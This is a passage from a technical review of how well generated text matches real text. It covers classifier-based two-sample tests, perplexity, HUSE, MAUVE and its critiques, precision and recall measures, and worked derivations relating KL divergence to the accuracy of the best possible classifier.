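Dialogue researchers soon took up the idea, because a good reply may share no words with the reply in the data and they needed a measure that allowed for this. Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, tested the model behind Smart Reply, a Google feature that suggests answers to emails. Privacy rules prevented engineers from reading the emails, so they could not use human judges. The classifier identified the model's replies 62.5% of the time and found two faults that people had already noticed: the replies had the wrong lengths and relied too much on phrases such as "Thank you". Among replies of the same length, the classifier's ranking had almost no correlation with the model's own probabilities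 (−0.02). Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence, however, that people would prefer a model that fooled the classifier more often.

### Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments

By 2016 the method was in use in several fields, but few researchers had compared it with other tests. Lopez-Paz and Oquab did so using a neural network with only 20 hidden units and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an example from the most similar training examples. When both samples came from the same distribution, the false alarm rate stayed within the intended 5% at sample sizes from 25 to 10,000. When one came from a normal distribution and the other from a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails, a specialised test for single measurements performed best, with the neural network close behind.

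One experiment on text used 5,903 papers from a machine-learning conference. With false alarms limited to 1%, a neural-network classifier distinguished all five pairs of topics, such as deep learning and Bayesian inference, in all 500 trials. An established test that compares average similarities within and between the samples detected the difference in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the pair. On photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, the network detected the difference in 99.7% of trials, and two other tests detected it in all of them.

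These results show that the method is competitive, but the samples it had to tell apart were very different. Papers on deep learning and on Bayesian inference use different words, and a reader could separate most of them at a glance. A good language model uses nearly the same words as its data, in nearly the same proportions, so its text is much harder for a small classifier to distinguish from the data.

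### Reasons for using it

The test needs only samples of text, not probabilities, so an evaluator can compare two models with different tokenizers without any conversion. The classifier can use its own tokenizer. When a model can produce samples but not likelihoods, the alternatives to the test can be poor. Goodfellow and colleagues had to estimate the likelihood of their image generator by placing a small bell curve around each generated image, a method they described as unreliable for data with many dimensions.

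The scale also has a fixed zero point of 50% accuracy for any corpus and any language. The distance from 50% is easy to interpret because it relates directly to total variation distance.

A third advantage is that the classifier judges whole documents. Suppose a model matches its data exactly, except that one in ten of the documents it generates falls into an endless loop of the same sentence. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of 55%, and an evaluator with a few thousand documents would easily detect the fault. Perplexity would hardly change, because the model still gives each real document 0.9 times its true probability, which adds only 0.105 nats to the document's loss. For a document of 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.0001 nats per token, enough to raise perplexity from 20.000 to 20.002.

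Finally, the test shows where the model goes wrong. In *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, a review written for physicists, Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026) note that C(x)/(1 − C(x)) estimates P(x)/Q(x) when C(x) is the output of a well-trained classifier. For "the cat purrs" and model B, the ratio is 128, so the string is 128 times as common in the language as in the model's output. An evaluator can sort documents by this ratio and read those at either end. High ratios mark kinds of text that the model produces too rarely, and low ratios mark kinds that it produces too often. Perplexity can help find the first group, through real documents with a high loss, but not the second, because it is never computed on the model's own text.

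### Trivial artifacts

Critics object that a classifier may succeed by detecting a difference nobody cares about. Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran into this problem when they tested image generators trained on photographs of bedrooms and faces. Classifiers that worked directly on pixels identified the generated images almost perfectly, however convincing the images looked. The generators left a faint checkerboard pattern, which was enough to distinguish their images from the photographs.

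The result was correct, because images with a checkerboard pattern do come from a different distribution. But good and bad generators got the same score, so the test couldn't rank them. Lopez-Paz and Oquab therefore ran the images through a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and gave the classifier only that network's summary of each image. The scores then differed between generators. Lopez-Paz and Oquab thought the resulting order was useful for choosing a generator, though they admitted that it was hard to check objectively. A classifier that works on a summary still gives a valid lower limit on the total variation distance, since it is also a classifier of the full images. But the choice of summary determines which differences the classifier can detect.

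Generated text can also have superficial features that let a classifier tell it from real text. In the Smart Reply experiment, the classifier relied so heavily on length that it favoured long replies even when they made no sense. Matching formats and lengths in advance removes the obvious clues, and inspecting the documents the classifier is most certain about helps to find the rest.

A subtler form of the objection is that a classifier can respond to patterns no reader would notice. Bruni and Fernández (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, asked people and a classifier to tell real replies from generated ones in three collections of dialogue. People were right between 47% and 52% of the time, which is chance level, and the classifier between 57% and 70%. The test used only 30 generated replies per collection. If there were also 30 real ones, the 70% result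 is about 3.1 standard deviations above chance, but the 57% result is only 1.0 above it and could easily be luck. Still, the best result suggests that the classifier used differences that people missed. Such differences may not matter to someone building a chatbot, but they count as much as any others in measuring how closely a model matches its data.

### Dependence on the classifier

The more serious objection is that the score depends on the classifier. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, one classifier scored 22 points above chance on the autoencoder's sentences, and the other scored 36 points above chance on the same sentences. Friedman had already warned that the power of the test can depend heavily on this choice. For example, decision trees are good at finding differences in a few variables, and nearest-neighbour methods at finding small differences spread over many.

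A classifier's failure to detect differences always makes the model look closer to its data than it is. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, note that a classifier that labels replies at random would give any dialogue system a perfect score. They proposed testing the classifier on tasks where the correct accuracy is known. Its accuracy should be 50% when both sets of replies come from people or both come from the machine, and 100% when it has to separate real replies from random ones or from the line that follows the real reply. The average gap between actual and expected accuracy ranged from 0.152 for the best of four classifiers to 0.232 for the worst.

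The checks with an expected accuracy of 50% reveal mistakes in the procedure, such as documents that appear in both the training and the test part. The checks with an expected accuracy of 100% reveal a weak classifier, but that target is too high because a random reply such as "I don't know" often fits the conversation by chance. In Bruni and Fernández's experiment, people could tell real replies from random ones only 64% to 68% of the time. An evaluator can set a more exact target by planting a known fault in real documents, such as a repeated sentence in one document out of ten, and checking that the classifier gets close to 55%, the best possible accuracy.

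Diefenbacher and colleagues suggest another check, in which the evaluator weights each generated document by its estimated ratio P(x)/Q(x) and compares the weighted collection with the real one, for instance in how often particular words occur. If the classifier has found all the differences, the two collections should agree. Any remaining gap is a difference the classifier missed, but agreement on a few such statistics doesn't prove that it missed nothing.

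Because each classifier gives a lower limit, an evaluator can train several and use the one that scores highest on documents outside the test part. A score of 70% from any valid classifier still holds if other classifiers score lower. A score of 51% is harder to interpret, because the model may be very good or the classifier may be poor. Comparisons between models have the same uncertainty. If one model scores 55% and another 60%, the first may be closer to the data, or the classifier may be worse at detecting its faults.

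## Measures that combine or replace the two

Perplexity barely changes when a model overproduces some kind of text, and a classifier test can miss a fault if its classifier is weak. Some researchers therefore give the model's probabilities to a classifier. Others use neither method and instead compare real and generated text through clusters, overlaps or word counts.

### HUSE: human ratings and model probabilities

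The best possible classifier needs only two numbers for each text, P(x) and Q(x). *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) uses this fact to define a measure called HUSE. The language model supplies Q(x). Nobody can compute P(x), so HUSE replaces log P(x) with the average rating from twenty crowdworkers, who scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for how "typical" it was. On short Reddit comments, which recur often enough for their frequency to be counted, the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of the comment's frequency.

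Hashimoto and colleagues computed a score called HUSE from 100 real and 100 generated sentences. They reduced each sentence to two numbers, its average human rating and its log-probability under the model divided by its length. A nearest-neighbour classifier then used the 16 most similar of the other 199 sentences to guess whether each sentence was real or generated. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 1 when the classifier does no better than chance and 0 when it makes no mistakes. With the best possible classifier, it would equal 1 minus the total variation distance. Like any trained classifier's score, HUSE can show that a generator is far from the data but not that it is close.

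Running the same classifier on the ratings alone gives HUSE-Q, which measures quality. Any further drop when the model's probabilities are added must come from sentences that people find normal but the model produces too rarely or too often. Hashimoto and colleagues treat this as lost diversity:

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

The language of four strings shows how the split works if the ratings reflect P perfectly. Model B gives "the cat sleeps" and "the cat purrs" the correct total probability of 1/4, and the two strings have the same rating. A classifier that sees only the ratings therefore can't distinguish the model from P, and HUSE-Q is 1. Adding the model's probabilities lets the classifier single out "the cat purrs", so HUSE and HUSE-D both fall to 0.88. Model A produces the most typical string too rarely, and the classifier can detect this fully from the ratings. HUSE and HUSE-Q are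 both 0.75, and HUSE-D is 1.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested several systems at temperature 1.0, which is plain sampling, and at 0.7, which shifts probability towards the most likely words. The table also includes a system that retrieved existing story endings instead of writing them.

| Task | System | HUSE | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | temperature 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
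| News headlines | temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Reddit replies | temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Reddit replies | temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story endings | temperature 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Story endings | retrieval | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Lowering the temperature made the headlines look almost human to the raters, but made them much easier to separate from real ones. The raters found the real headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office" as typical as the model's own, but the model would hardly ever have written it. With 200 sentences, the standard error of a HUSE score is about 0.06, so the fall from 0.53 to 0.26 for headlines is clear, but the fall from 0.56 to 0.49 for Reddit replies could be chance. A language model trained on news sentences scored 0.86, so the classifier was right 57% of the time.

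HUSE avoids the difficulty of training a classifier on text, but it requires 4,000 ratings per system. Hashimoto and colleagues found that harder comparisons need more raters per sentence, so the number of ratings needed rises as models improve. They tested only single sentences, so their results do not show whether HUSE would detect a long document that drifts off its subject. Like perplexity, HUSE also needs the model's probabilities. Nucleus sampling, which drops the least likely tokens at each step, gives some real sentences a probability of zero, and it is unclear how HUSE should handle them.

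### MAUVE: clusters and a curve of mixtures

MAUVE needs neither ratings nor the model's probabilities. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, wanted a score that would reflect both text that the model writes but people don't, which makes KL(Q||P) large, and text that people write but the model doesn't, which makes KL(P||Q) large. Because either divergence can be infinite, they compare P and Q with a mixture of the two:

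R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q

For each λ between 0 and 1, the two divergences from the mixture give a point in a unit square:

( exp(−c · KL(Q||R_λ)), exp(−c · KL(P||R_λ)) )

The constant c only sets the scale, and Pillutla and colleagues recommend 5. When λ is close to 0, the mixture is almost entirely model text, and the second coordinate depends on KL(P||Q), which determines perplexity when P is fixed. When λ is close to 1, the first coordinate depends on KL(Q||P). At λ = 1/2, the average of the divergences of P and Q from the mixture is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. MAUVE is the area under the curve. It equals 1 if P and Q are the same and approaches 0 as they become more different.

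Since nobody knows P, the calculation uses samples:

1. The evaluator collects about 5,000 real documents and 5,000 generated ones.
2. A separate language model, usually GPT-2 Large, reads each document. Its internal state after the last token, a list of 1,280 numbers, serves as the document's embedding. Documents with similar content tend to have similar embeddings.
3. A clustering program sorts all 10,000 embeddings into 500 groups of near neighbours.
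4. The evaluator counts what share of the real documents and what share of the generated ones fall into each cluster. These two histograms take the place of P and Q in the formulas.

Pillutla and colleagues first checked the score against differences that researchers already knew about. Web text from the largest GPT-2 model scored 0.016 when the program always chose the most likely next token, which produces repetitive text. It scored 0.882 under plain sampling and 0.940 under nucleus sampling. The score also rose with model size and fell as the generated texts got longer.

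They then had 214 crowdworkers compare continuations from eight combinations of model and sampling rule. The rank correlation between MAUVE and the human ranking was 0.952 for how human-like the text was, 0.857 for how sensible and 0.810 for how interesting. For generative perplexity, the correlations were 0.810, 0.738 and 0.643. These figures are rough, since a correlation of 0.952 means that two pairs of neighbours swapped places in a ranking of only eight systems. The crowdworkers judged continuations in pairs, so their judgments could not show that a generator keeps writing the same few kinds of text.

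MAUVE's ranking of generators had a correlation with the ranking by trained classifiers' accuracy of 0.956 on news and 0.893 on stories. An evaluator could therefore use MAUVE to get nearly the same ranking without training a classifier for each generator, at least for models from 2021.

### Why the clusters matter

Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, argued that MAUVE succeeds for a different reason than its designers thought. The divergence between two sets of documents is the divergence between their cluster histograms plus the divergence between the documents inside each cluster. MAUVE ignores the second part, so the histogram figure can only understate the true one, and it did so severely. Probabilities from a simple model based on sequences of up to five words, fitted to the generated text,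 correlated strongly with the generator's probabilities, while the cluster probabilities correlated negatively with them.

Yet the score agreed with people because of the clusters. Pimentel and colleagues calculated five divergences, including MAUVE's, once from word-sequence models and once from clusters. All five agreed better with the human ranking when calculated from clusters. KL(Q||P) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence did slightly better than the area under MAUVE's curve.

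To find out what the clusters capture, Pimentel and colleagues compared 2,500 human-written web texts with 2,500 others that they had altered. Shuffling the words or deleting all common function words produced a large divergence. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect, and the texts without articles scored better than text from GPT-2 XL, though even a classifier based on word counts would separate them from normal English almost perfectly. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that this insensitivity may help when ranking strong generators, which rarely make grammatical mistakes, but it is a serious fault in a measure of how closely a model matches its data.

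### Problems with MAUVE found since 2025

In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) found another blind spot in MAUVE. Its score hardly changed when they replaced tokens near the beginning of a text with random ones, because the embedding comes from the last token. Averaging the embeddings over all tokens reduces this problem, but the score then drops close to zero when only 10% of the text is polluted with a meaningless token, and it can't distinguish moderate damage from severe damage. The score also varied with the number of documents and clusters, and it had not stabilized at 5,000 documents. Pillutla and colleagues had found that rankings barely changed between 100 and 5,000 clusters, so rankings may hold even when the scores change.

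The scores are not comparable across papers. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* reports about 0.01 for MDLM, a diffusion language model, on web text. *Consistent Diffusion Language Models* reports 0.90 to 0.96 for MDLM on the same corpus, but in that test the model filled in only half the tokens of each text and the rest were real. *ELF* (2026) reports 0.831 for its own model, using another embedding model and a million reference texts. *AURORA-LM* (2026) reports 0.768 for ELF's model, using texts of equal length and a different setup.

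The gap between *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) and *Consistent Diffusion Language Models* (2026) is the largest, and it comes mostly from the task, because any model looks good when half of its text is real.

The embedding model also affects MAUVE scores. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) notes that several popular ones use only the first 75 to 256 tokens of a text. Weaker embedding models also gave the same synthetic texts higher scores than a stronger one did. Two MAUVE scores are comparable only if they come from the same setup, whereas a given classifier accuracy implies the same lower bound on total variation distance in any setup.

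Kornhardt and colleagues propose a replacement called SOL. It represents each document as a cloud of points, the embeddings of all its tokens, and measures how far the clouds of one collection would have to move to match those of the other. On fresh samples from the eight systems in the MAUVE study, SOL had a worst-case correlation of 0.881 with the human-likeness ranking, against 0.857 for MAUVE with the same embedding model. With a newer embedding model, the correlations were 0.952 for SOL and 0.881 for MAUVE. Eight systems are too few for the first difference to mean much. SOL has no natural scale. Real web text scored about 2.1 against other real web text, and text from an ordinary language model scored 22.2, but neither score can be converted into a classifier's accuracy or a number of bits.

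### Precision and recall

A single score can't show whether a generator writes things it shouldn't or fails to write things it should. Precision is the share of generated text that could have come from the data, and recall is the share of the data that the generator could have produced:

precision = Q(texts that are possible under P)

recall = P(texts that are possible under Q)

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, illustrate the difference with news articles. Their reference collection contains world news and sport. One imitation contains only world news, and another is split equally between world news, sport, business and technology. If the reference is half world news and half sport, and the collections differ only in their topics, the measures have the following values.

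| Imitation | Precision | Recall | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) | Best classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World news only | 1 | 0.5 | infinite | 1 bit | 75% |
| Four topics | 0.5 | 1 | 1 bit | infinite | 75% |

MAUVE gave the two imitations almost identical scores because their curves are mirror images, with the same area under each. At λ = 1/2, the first imitation gives the point (0.24, 0.49) and the second gives (0.49, 0.24).

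We can't list every possible real text, so Le Bronnec and colleagues estimate which texts are possible from 4,000 real and 4,000 generated texts. They embed all the texts with GPT-2 Large and draw a ball around each real text, just large enough to reach its fourth-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated texts that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real texts that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated texts. Models tuned to follow instructions had higher precision and lower recall than the same models before tuning, and larger models had higher recall.

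The balls record whether text of some kind appears, not how often. In the language of four strings, models A and B can both produce every string, so both have perfect precision and recall although neither matches the data. An unusual real text also gets a very large ball, which may take in poor generated texts. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, therefore use an older definition based on probabilities, with a parameter λ that sets how large a shortfall counts:

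recall(λ) = Σ min(P(x), Q(x)/λ)

At λ = 1, recall equals 1 minus the total variation distance. At λ = 1/8, a string loses recall only if the model gives it less than an eighth of its true probability. Model A then has a recall of 1, and model B, which gives "the cat purrs" too little probability, has a recall of 0.88.

With this definition, Verine and colleagues showed that raising the temperature often lowers recall, although it makes text more varied. In most contexts only a small share of the vocabulary is acceptable, and a higher temperature gives more probability to the rest. If 1% of the probability at each step goes to unacceptable tokens, only about 37% of 100-token texts avoid them all. Verine and colleagues recommend training a model for recall and then lowering its temperature to gain precision. Their modified training losses raised recall in most experiments.

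Compression can also separate the two kinds of error. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) fit one simple compressor to real text and another to generated text, then count the extra bits per byte that each needs for new text from the other source. The excess on real text approximates KL(P||Q), and the excess on generated text approximates KL(Q||P). This recovers much of what perplexity measures without the model's probabilities or an embedding model. But the compressors predict each byte from a short context, so the method cannot detect faults that only show over long passages. Franca and Tong, who also rescored recent diffusion models with MAUVE and other measures, argue for reporting several measures together.

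### Word frequencies, lengths and other statistics

An evaluator can also check whether real and generated documents agree on some countable property of text. The best-known regularity is Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one. *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* (2018) found this law of little use because every model it tested followed it. Taylor's law, which describes how unevenly words are spread through a text, was more informative. Measurements based on it suggested that one change to a model had improved perplexity but weakened the model's long-range memory.

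Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, compared a million documents from each of several models with a million held-out Wikipedia documents. For properties such as length, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which runs from 0 to 1. For length, it is the largest gap, over all lengths, between the shares of real and generated documents no longer than that length. With samples this large, nearly any difference is statistically significant, so the size of the distance matters more than its significance.

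The results often conflicted with perplexity. A transformer had a perplexity of 23.5, and an LSTM, an older type of neural network, had 49.3. Yet under plain sampling the LSTM was closer to real text in document length (0.014 against 0.031), share of function words (0.008 against 0.023) and share of numbers and punctuation (0.037 against 0.081). The transformers came closest in how many different words a document uses, especially with nucleus sampling, but they introduced too few new words in long documents. Meister and Cotterell concluded that nucleus sampling often brings text closer to natural language, but in their results plain sampling was closer for word frequencies, and for document length with every neural model.

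They also found that Zipf's law is a poor standard. The real Wikipedia text was 0.148 away from the law's curve. The closest fit, at 0.119, came from a model that uses only the previous two words, paired with a sampling rule that made its text the worst in the study. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that even strings of random letters and spaces produce Zipf-like patterns. Comparing generated text directly with real text avoids relying on a law, but the main weakness remains. Under plain sampling, the two-word model matched individual word frequencies more closely than any of the neural networks.

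These tests take little compute and, unlike perplexity, identify the specific fault. But each detects only the property that someone chose to count, while a trained classifier can combine many properties and find others that nobody listed. Longer phrases are more revealing than single words. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that the frequency curves of human and machine text look very similar for single words but diverge increasingly for longer sequences, and that the machine text has fewer distinct phrases relative to its length. But counting longer phrases requires far more text, because most of them occur only once in any sample.

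## How a gap in perplexity translates into classifier accuracy

In the language of four strings, perplexity and classifier accuracy ranked two models in opposite orders, but both models had moderate scores on both measures. Real documents have hundreds or thousands of tokens, and at that length a model can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other. To illustrate this, we can invent three models that imitate the same data distribution P, in which every document has 1,000 tokens and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 20. The blurred model makes a small mistake on every token. The gapped model is right about almost everything but practically never writes one rare kind of document. The noisy model usually writes gibberish.

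| Model | KL divergence per document | Perplexity | Accuracy of the best possible classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 10 nats | 20.20 | 98.7% |
| Gapped | 10 nats | 20.20 | 50.05% |
| Noisy | 4.6 nats | 20.09 | 99.5% |

### Small errors on every token

Suppose that at each point in a document the plausible next tokens fall into two groups, and the real next token comes from each group half of the time. The blurred model gives the first group a probability of 0.43 and the second 0.57, though it gets the proportions within each group right. Its KL divergence on each token is

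½ ln(0.5/0.43) + ½ ln(0.5/0.57) ≈ 0.01 nats

By the chain rule, an average gap of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. This per-token gap raises perplexity by a factor of e^0.01, or about 1%, from 20 to 20.20.

The best possible classifier can identify which tokens belong to the neglected group at each point and count them. Real documents contain 500 of them on average, and the model's documents contain 430. Both counts vary from document to document with a standard deviation of about 16. A threshold of 465 is 2.2 standard deviations from either average, so a classifier that uses it misclassifies only 1.3% of documents.

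The same calculation works without the two groups. The best possible classifier labels a document as real when ln(P(x)/Q(x)) is above zero. This log ratio is the sum of one contribution per token. If the contributions are small and nearly independent, the sum approximately follows a normal distribution, and its mean on real documents is by definition the KL divergence. Its variance must then be twice the KL divergence. The reason is that the average of Q(x)/P(x) over real documents is the sum of Q(x) over all documents, which is 1. For a normal log ratio with mean m and variance v, this average is e^(−m + v/2), which equals 1 only if v = 2m. On the model's own documents the log ratio has the same variance and a mean of −m. The accuracy is therefore

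Φ( KL / √(2 KL) ) = Φ( √(KL/2) )

where Φ is the same function as in the formula for the power of a classifier test. For 10 nats this is Φ(2.24), or 98.7%. If the classifier sees only 100 tokens of each document, the KL divergence is 1 nat and the accuracy falls to 76%. With 10 tokens it is 59%. The difference between the two means grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so long documents are much easier to tell apart than short ones.

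The result assumes that the classifier uses the exact distributions P and Q, which no trained classifier does, and that the errors are spread over many tokens in every document.

Under these assumptions a classifier is far more sensitive than perplexity. The best possible classifier would be right 55% of the time on 1,000 tokens if the blurred model's KL divergence were only about 0.03 nats per document, which would raise its perplexity from 20 to 20.0006. Gaps between real models are much wider. Ignoring any change of tokenizer, the log-perplexities that OpenAI published for its own code differ enough that the worst of those models must be at least 0.19 nats per token from a perfect match, or 190 nats over 1,000 tokens. Unless a few documents account for most of that loss, the best possible classifier would almost never mistake the model's code for OpenAI's. It would probably score close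 to 100% against every model on the list, so its accuracy could not be used to rank them. When a trained classifier scores only 70% on long documents, the reason may be more that the classifier is weak than that the language model closely matches its data.

### A very large error on a few documents

The gapped model matches P except on 0.1% of documents, to which it gives e^−10,000 times their true probability. Its loss on these documents is 10 nats per token higher than P's, as could happen if they were in a language that hardly appeared in its training data. Averaged over all documents, the extra loss is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 nats per document, the same as for the blurred model. (The probability taken from these documents goes to the others, which changes the result by only 0.001 nats.) Perplexity therefore can't be used to tell the two models apart.

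The model has misplaced 0.001 of the probability, so the total variation distance is 0.001 and the best possible accuracy is 1/2 + 0.001/2 = 50.05%. A classifier can recognise the neglected documents as real, but it can only guess about the other 99.9%.

The classifier's accuracy barely depends on how much the model underestimates the probability of these documents. If the model gave them a tenth of their true probability instead of e^−10,000 of it, the accuracy would be 50.045%, practically the same as before, but the KL divergence would fall from 10 nats to about 0.0014.

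### A model that writes mostly gibberish

The noisy model follows P 1% of the time and otherwise strings tokens together at random. It is a text version of the image example from Theis and colleagues, who credit the argument to a 2015 paper by van den Oord and Dambre. If N is the distribution of the gibberish, then

Q(x) = 0.01 P(x) + 0.99 N(x) ≥ 0.01 P(x)

so the model never gives a real document less than a hundredth of its true probability. The loss is at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats per document, however long the document is. Over 1,000 tokens that comes to 0.0046 nats per token and a perplexity of 20.09, which is better than the other two models achieve.

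Suppose a classifier labels gibberish as generated and everything else as real. If the gibberish never happens to look like real text, the classifier correctly labels every real document and about 99% of the generated ones, for an accuracy of 99.5%. A model this easy to detect can't have a KL divergence noticeably below 4.6 nats, so the noisy model's perplexity is about as low as possible for a model with such poor output.

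Theis and colleagues also explain why such a model can still be useful. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token from the real text before it, and the noisy model needs very little real text to predict well. Suppose a real token typically has a probability of 1/20 under P and 1/50,000 under N. The odds that the document comes from P rather than N start at 1 to 99. Each real token multiplies them by 2,500, so they are about 25 to 1 after the first token and 63,000 to 1 after the second. From then on, the model's predictions are nearly identical to P's.

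The classifier's accuracy therefore depends on how the evaluator collects the samples. If the noisy model generates documents without a prompt, a classifier detects it almost every time. If the model continues the first sentence of a real document, the continuation is almost certainly an exact draw from P, so no classifier can do much better than chance. The 99.5% matters little to a developer who only wants the model to complete other people's text.

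### Pinsker's inequality

The gapped model shows that a large KL divergence doesn't imply an accurate classifier. Pinsker's inequality does guarantee something in the other direction, namely that a small KL divergence rules one out:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P||Q) / 2)

with the KL divergence in nats. The best possible accuracy is therefore at most ½ + ½√(KL/2). For the blurred model this gives the following limits.

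| Tokens the classifier sees | KL divergence | Accuracy (normal approximation) | Limit from Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 nats | 59% | 61% |
| 100 | 1 nat | 76% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 10 nats | 98.7% | none |

Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so Pinsker's inequality is informative only when the KL divergence is below 2 nats. For a 1,000-token document, that is 0.002 nats per token, or a perplexity below 20.04 when the best possible is 20. No one has shown that a language model comes this close to its data, so the inequality gives no useful limit on accuracy for whole documents. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^−KL), always gives a limit below 1, but at 10 nats it limits accuracy only to 99.999%.

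An evaluator can also use Pinsker's inequality to get a lower limit on the KL divergence from a classifier's accuracy. If the true accuracy is 75%, the total variation distance is at least 0.5, so the KL divergence is at least 0.5 nats per document. This guarantees only that the model's perplexity is at least 20.01.

### Using a classifier to improve a model

Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) argue in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* that training a text generator to fool a classifier, as in Goodfellow's adversarial networks, is a roundabout way of maximising likelihood. They offer this as the reason the method never caught on for language as it had for images.

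The model with the best likelihood can be easy to distinguish from the data. Suppose someone models the ages of everyone alive as equally likely from 0 up to some maximum. When this example was written, the oldest living person was 119, so any lower maximum gives that person probability zero and makes the KL divergence infinite. The maximum with the best likelihood is therefore 119. But under this model about 17% of people are 100 or older, which a classifier would easily detect. A lower maximum would produce a more realistic population, even though its log-likelihood would be infinitely worse.

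Alvarez-Melis and colleagues attribute the conflict to the model having only one adjustable parameter. They also consider log-linear models, a more flexible family in which the probability of a text depends on a weighted sum of its features, such as how often it contains "the". They show that the rate at which KL divergence changes with a feature's weight is the difference between that feature's average in the model's text and in real text. The weights that maximize likelihood make this difference zero for every feature, so no feature on its own can help a classifier.

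Their result for models in general uses a distinguisher, a function f that outputs 0 or 1 on a text. Suppose f outputs 1 mainly on texts that the model writes too often. Its advantage a is its average output on the model's text, f_Q, minus its average output on real text, f_P. An advantage of 0.1 means that f is right 55% of the time when half of the texts are real. The developer can then make a new model by reducing the probability of every text that f flags:

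Q′(x) = Q(x) · e^(−a f(x)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1, which is the average of e^(−a f(x)) over the old model's texts. The average log-probability of real text rises by −a f_P − ln Z. Two standard inequalities, ln Z ≤ Z − 1 and e^(−t) ≤ 1 − t + t²/2, show that ln Z is at most −a f_Q + a²/2. The gain is therefore at least

a (f_Q − f_P) − a²/2 = a²/2

nats per text. So any distinguisher that works shows the developer how to lower the model's loss. The guaranteed gain is small, since a can't exceed 1 and one step is therefore sure of half a nat at most. For the blurred model, whose best distinguisher has an advantage of 0.97, the guarantee is 0.47 of the 10 nats.

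Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also prove a converse. If another model's loss is lower by g nats per text, and the two models' probabilities differ by at most a factor of C on any text, then some distinguisher has an advantage of at least g/(2 ln C). Comparing the gapped model with a perfect one gives g = 10 and ln C = 10,000, so the guaranteed advantage is 0.0005, half the true advantage of 0.001. The guaranteed advantage is so small because the model's errors, where it makes them, are so extreme.

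The repair is hard to carry out in practice because calculating Z requires a sum over every possible text. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues instead have the distinguisher judge only the next token after a stretch of real text, so the sum runs over just the vocabulary. Developers can repeat the repair until no distinguisher available to them has an average advantage above some threshold ε. If the model starts with a loss of 3 nats per token and ε is 0.1, this takes at most 600 rounds. Each round adds the distinguisher's network to the model, so the result is a larger model with a lower loss. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues conclude that developers might as well train a larger model from the start.

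### Distinguishers that read several tokens

Some faults are easier to detect from several tokens together than from the next token alone. For example, checking that two numbers multiply to a given third is easy once both are written out, but predicting their digits one at a time may be very hard. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, extend the argument to distinguishers that read k tokens at once.

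In their setup, a real document of n tokens is cut off at some position, and either its real next k tokens or the model's own continuation follows. The distinguisher reads the text so far and the k new tokens, and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage a is the difference between its average output on the model's continuations and on the real ones, averaged over all positions in the document. Cao and Vempala prove that a distinguisher with advantage a makes it possible to lower the model's KL divergence by at least

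a² n / (4k)

nats per document. The proof has three steps:

1. Divide the document into consecutive blocks of k tokens. The first block can start at any of k different positions, which gives k different ways to divide it. Since the advantage averages a over all of them, at least one division has an advantage of a or more.
2. In that division, multiply the model's probability of each flagged block by e^(−a) and rescale, as before. The blocks do not overlap, so every block can be changed at once, and each one gains a²/2 nats on average.
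3. The document contains at least n/(2k) blocks, and multiplying the two figures gives the result.

For a distinguisher with an advantage of 0.1 on windows of 10 tokens, the guaranteed gain on a 1,000-token document is 0.01 × 1,000 / 40 = 0.25 nats. This is 0.00025 nats per token, which lowers perplexity by 0.025%, for example from 20.000 to 19.995. A fault that lets a classifier reach 55% accuracy on ten-token windows may therefore correspond to a change in perplexity that few papers would report.

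Pinsker's inequality becomes useful again for short windows. Cao and Vempala derive the version

a ≤ √( k · KL / (2n) )

which limits the advantage on k tokens even when the whole document has a large KL divergence. For the blurred model and ten tokens the limit is 0.22, and the normal approximation gives 0.18. The same formula shows that an advantage of 0.1 on ten tokens requires a KL divergence of at least 2 nats per document, of which the distinguisher is sure to recover 0.25.

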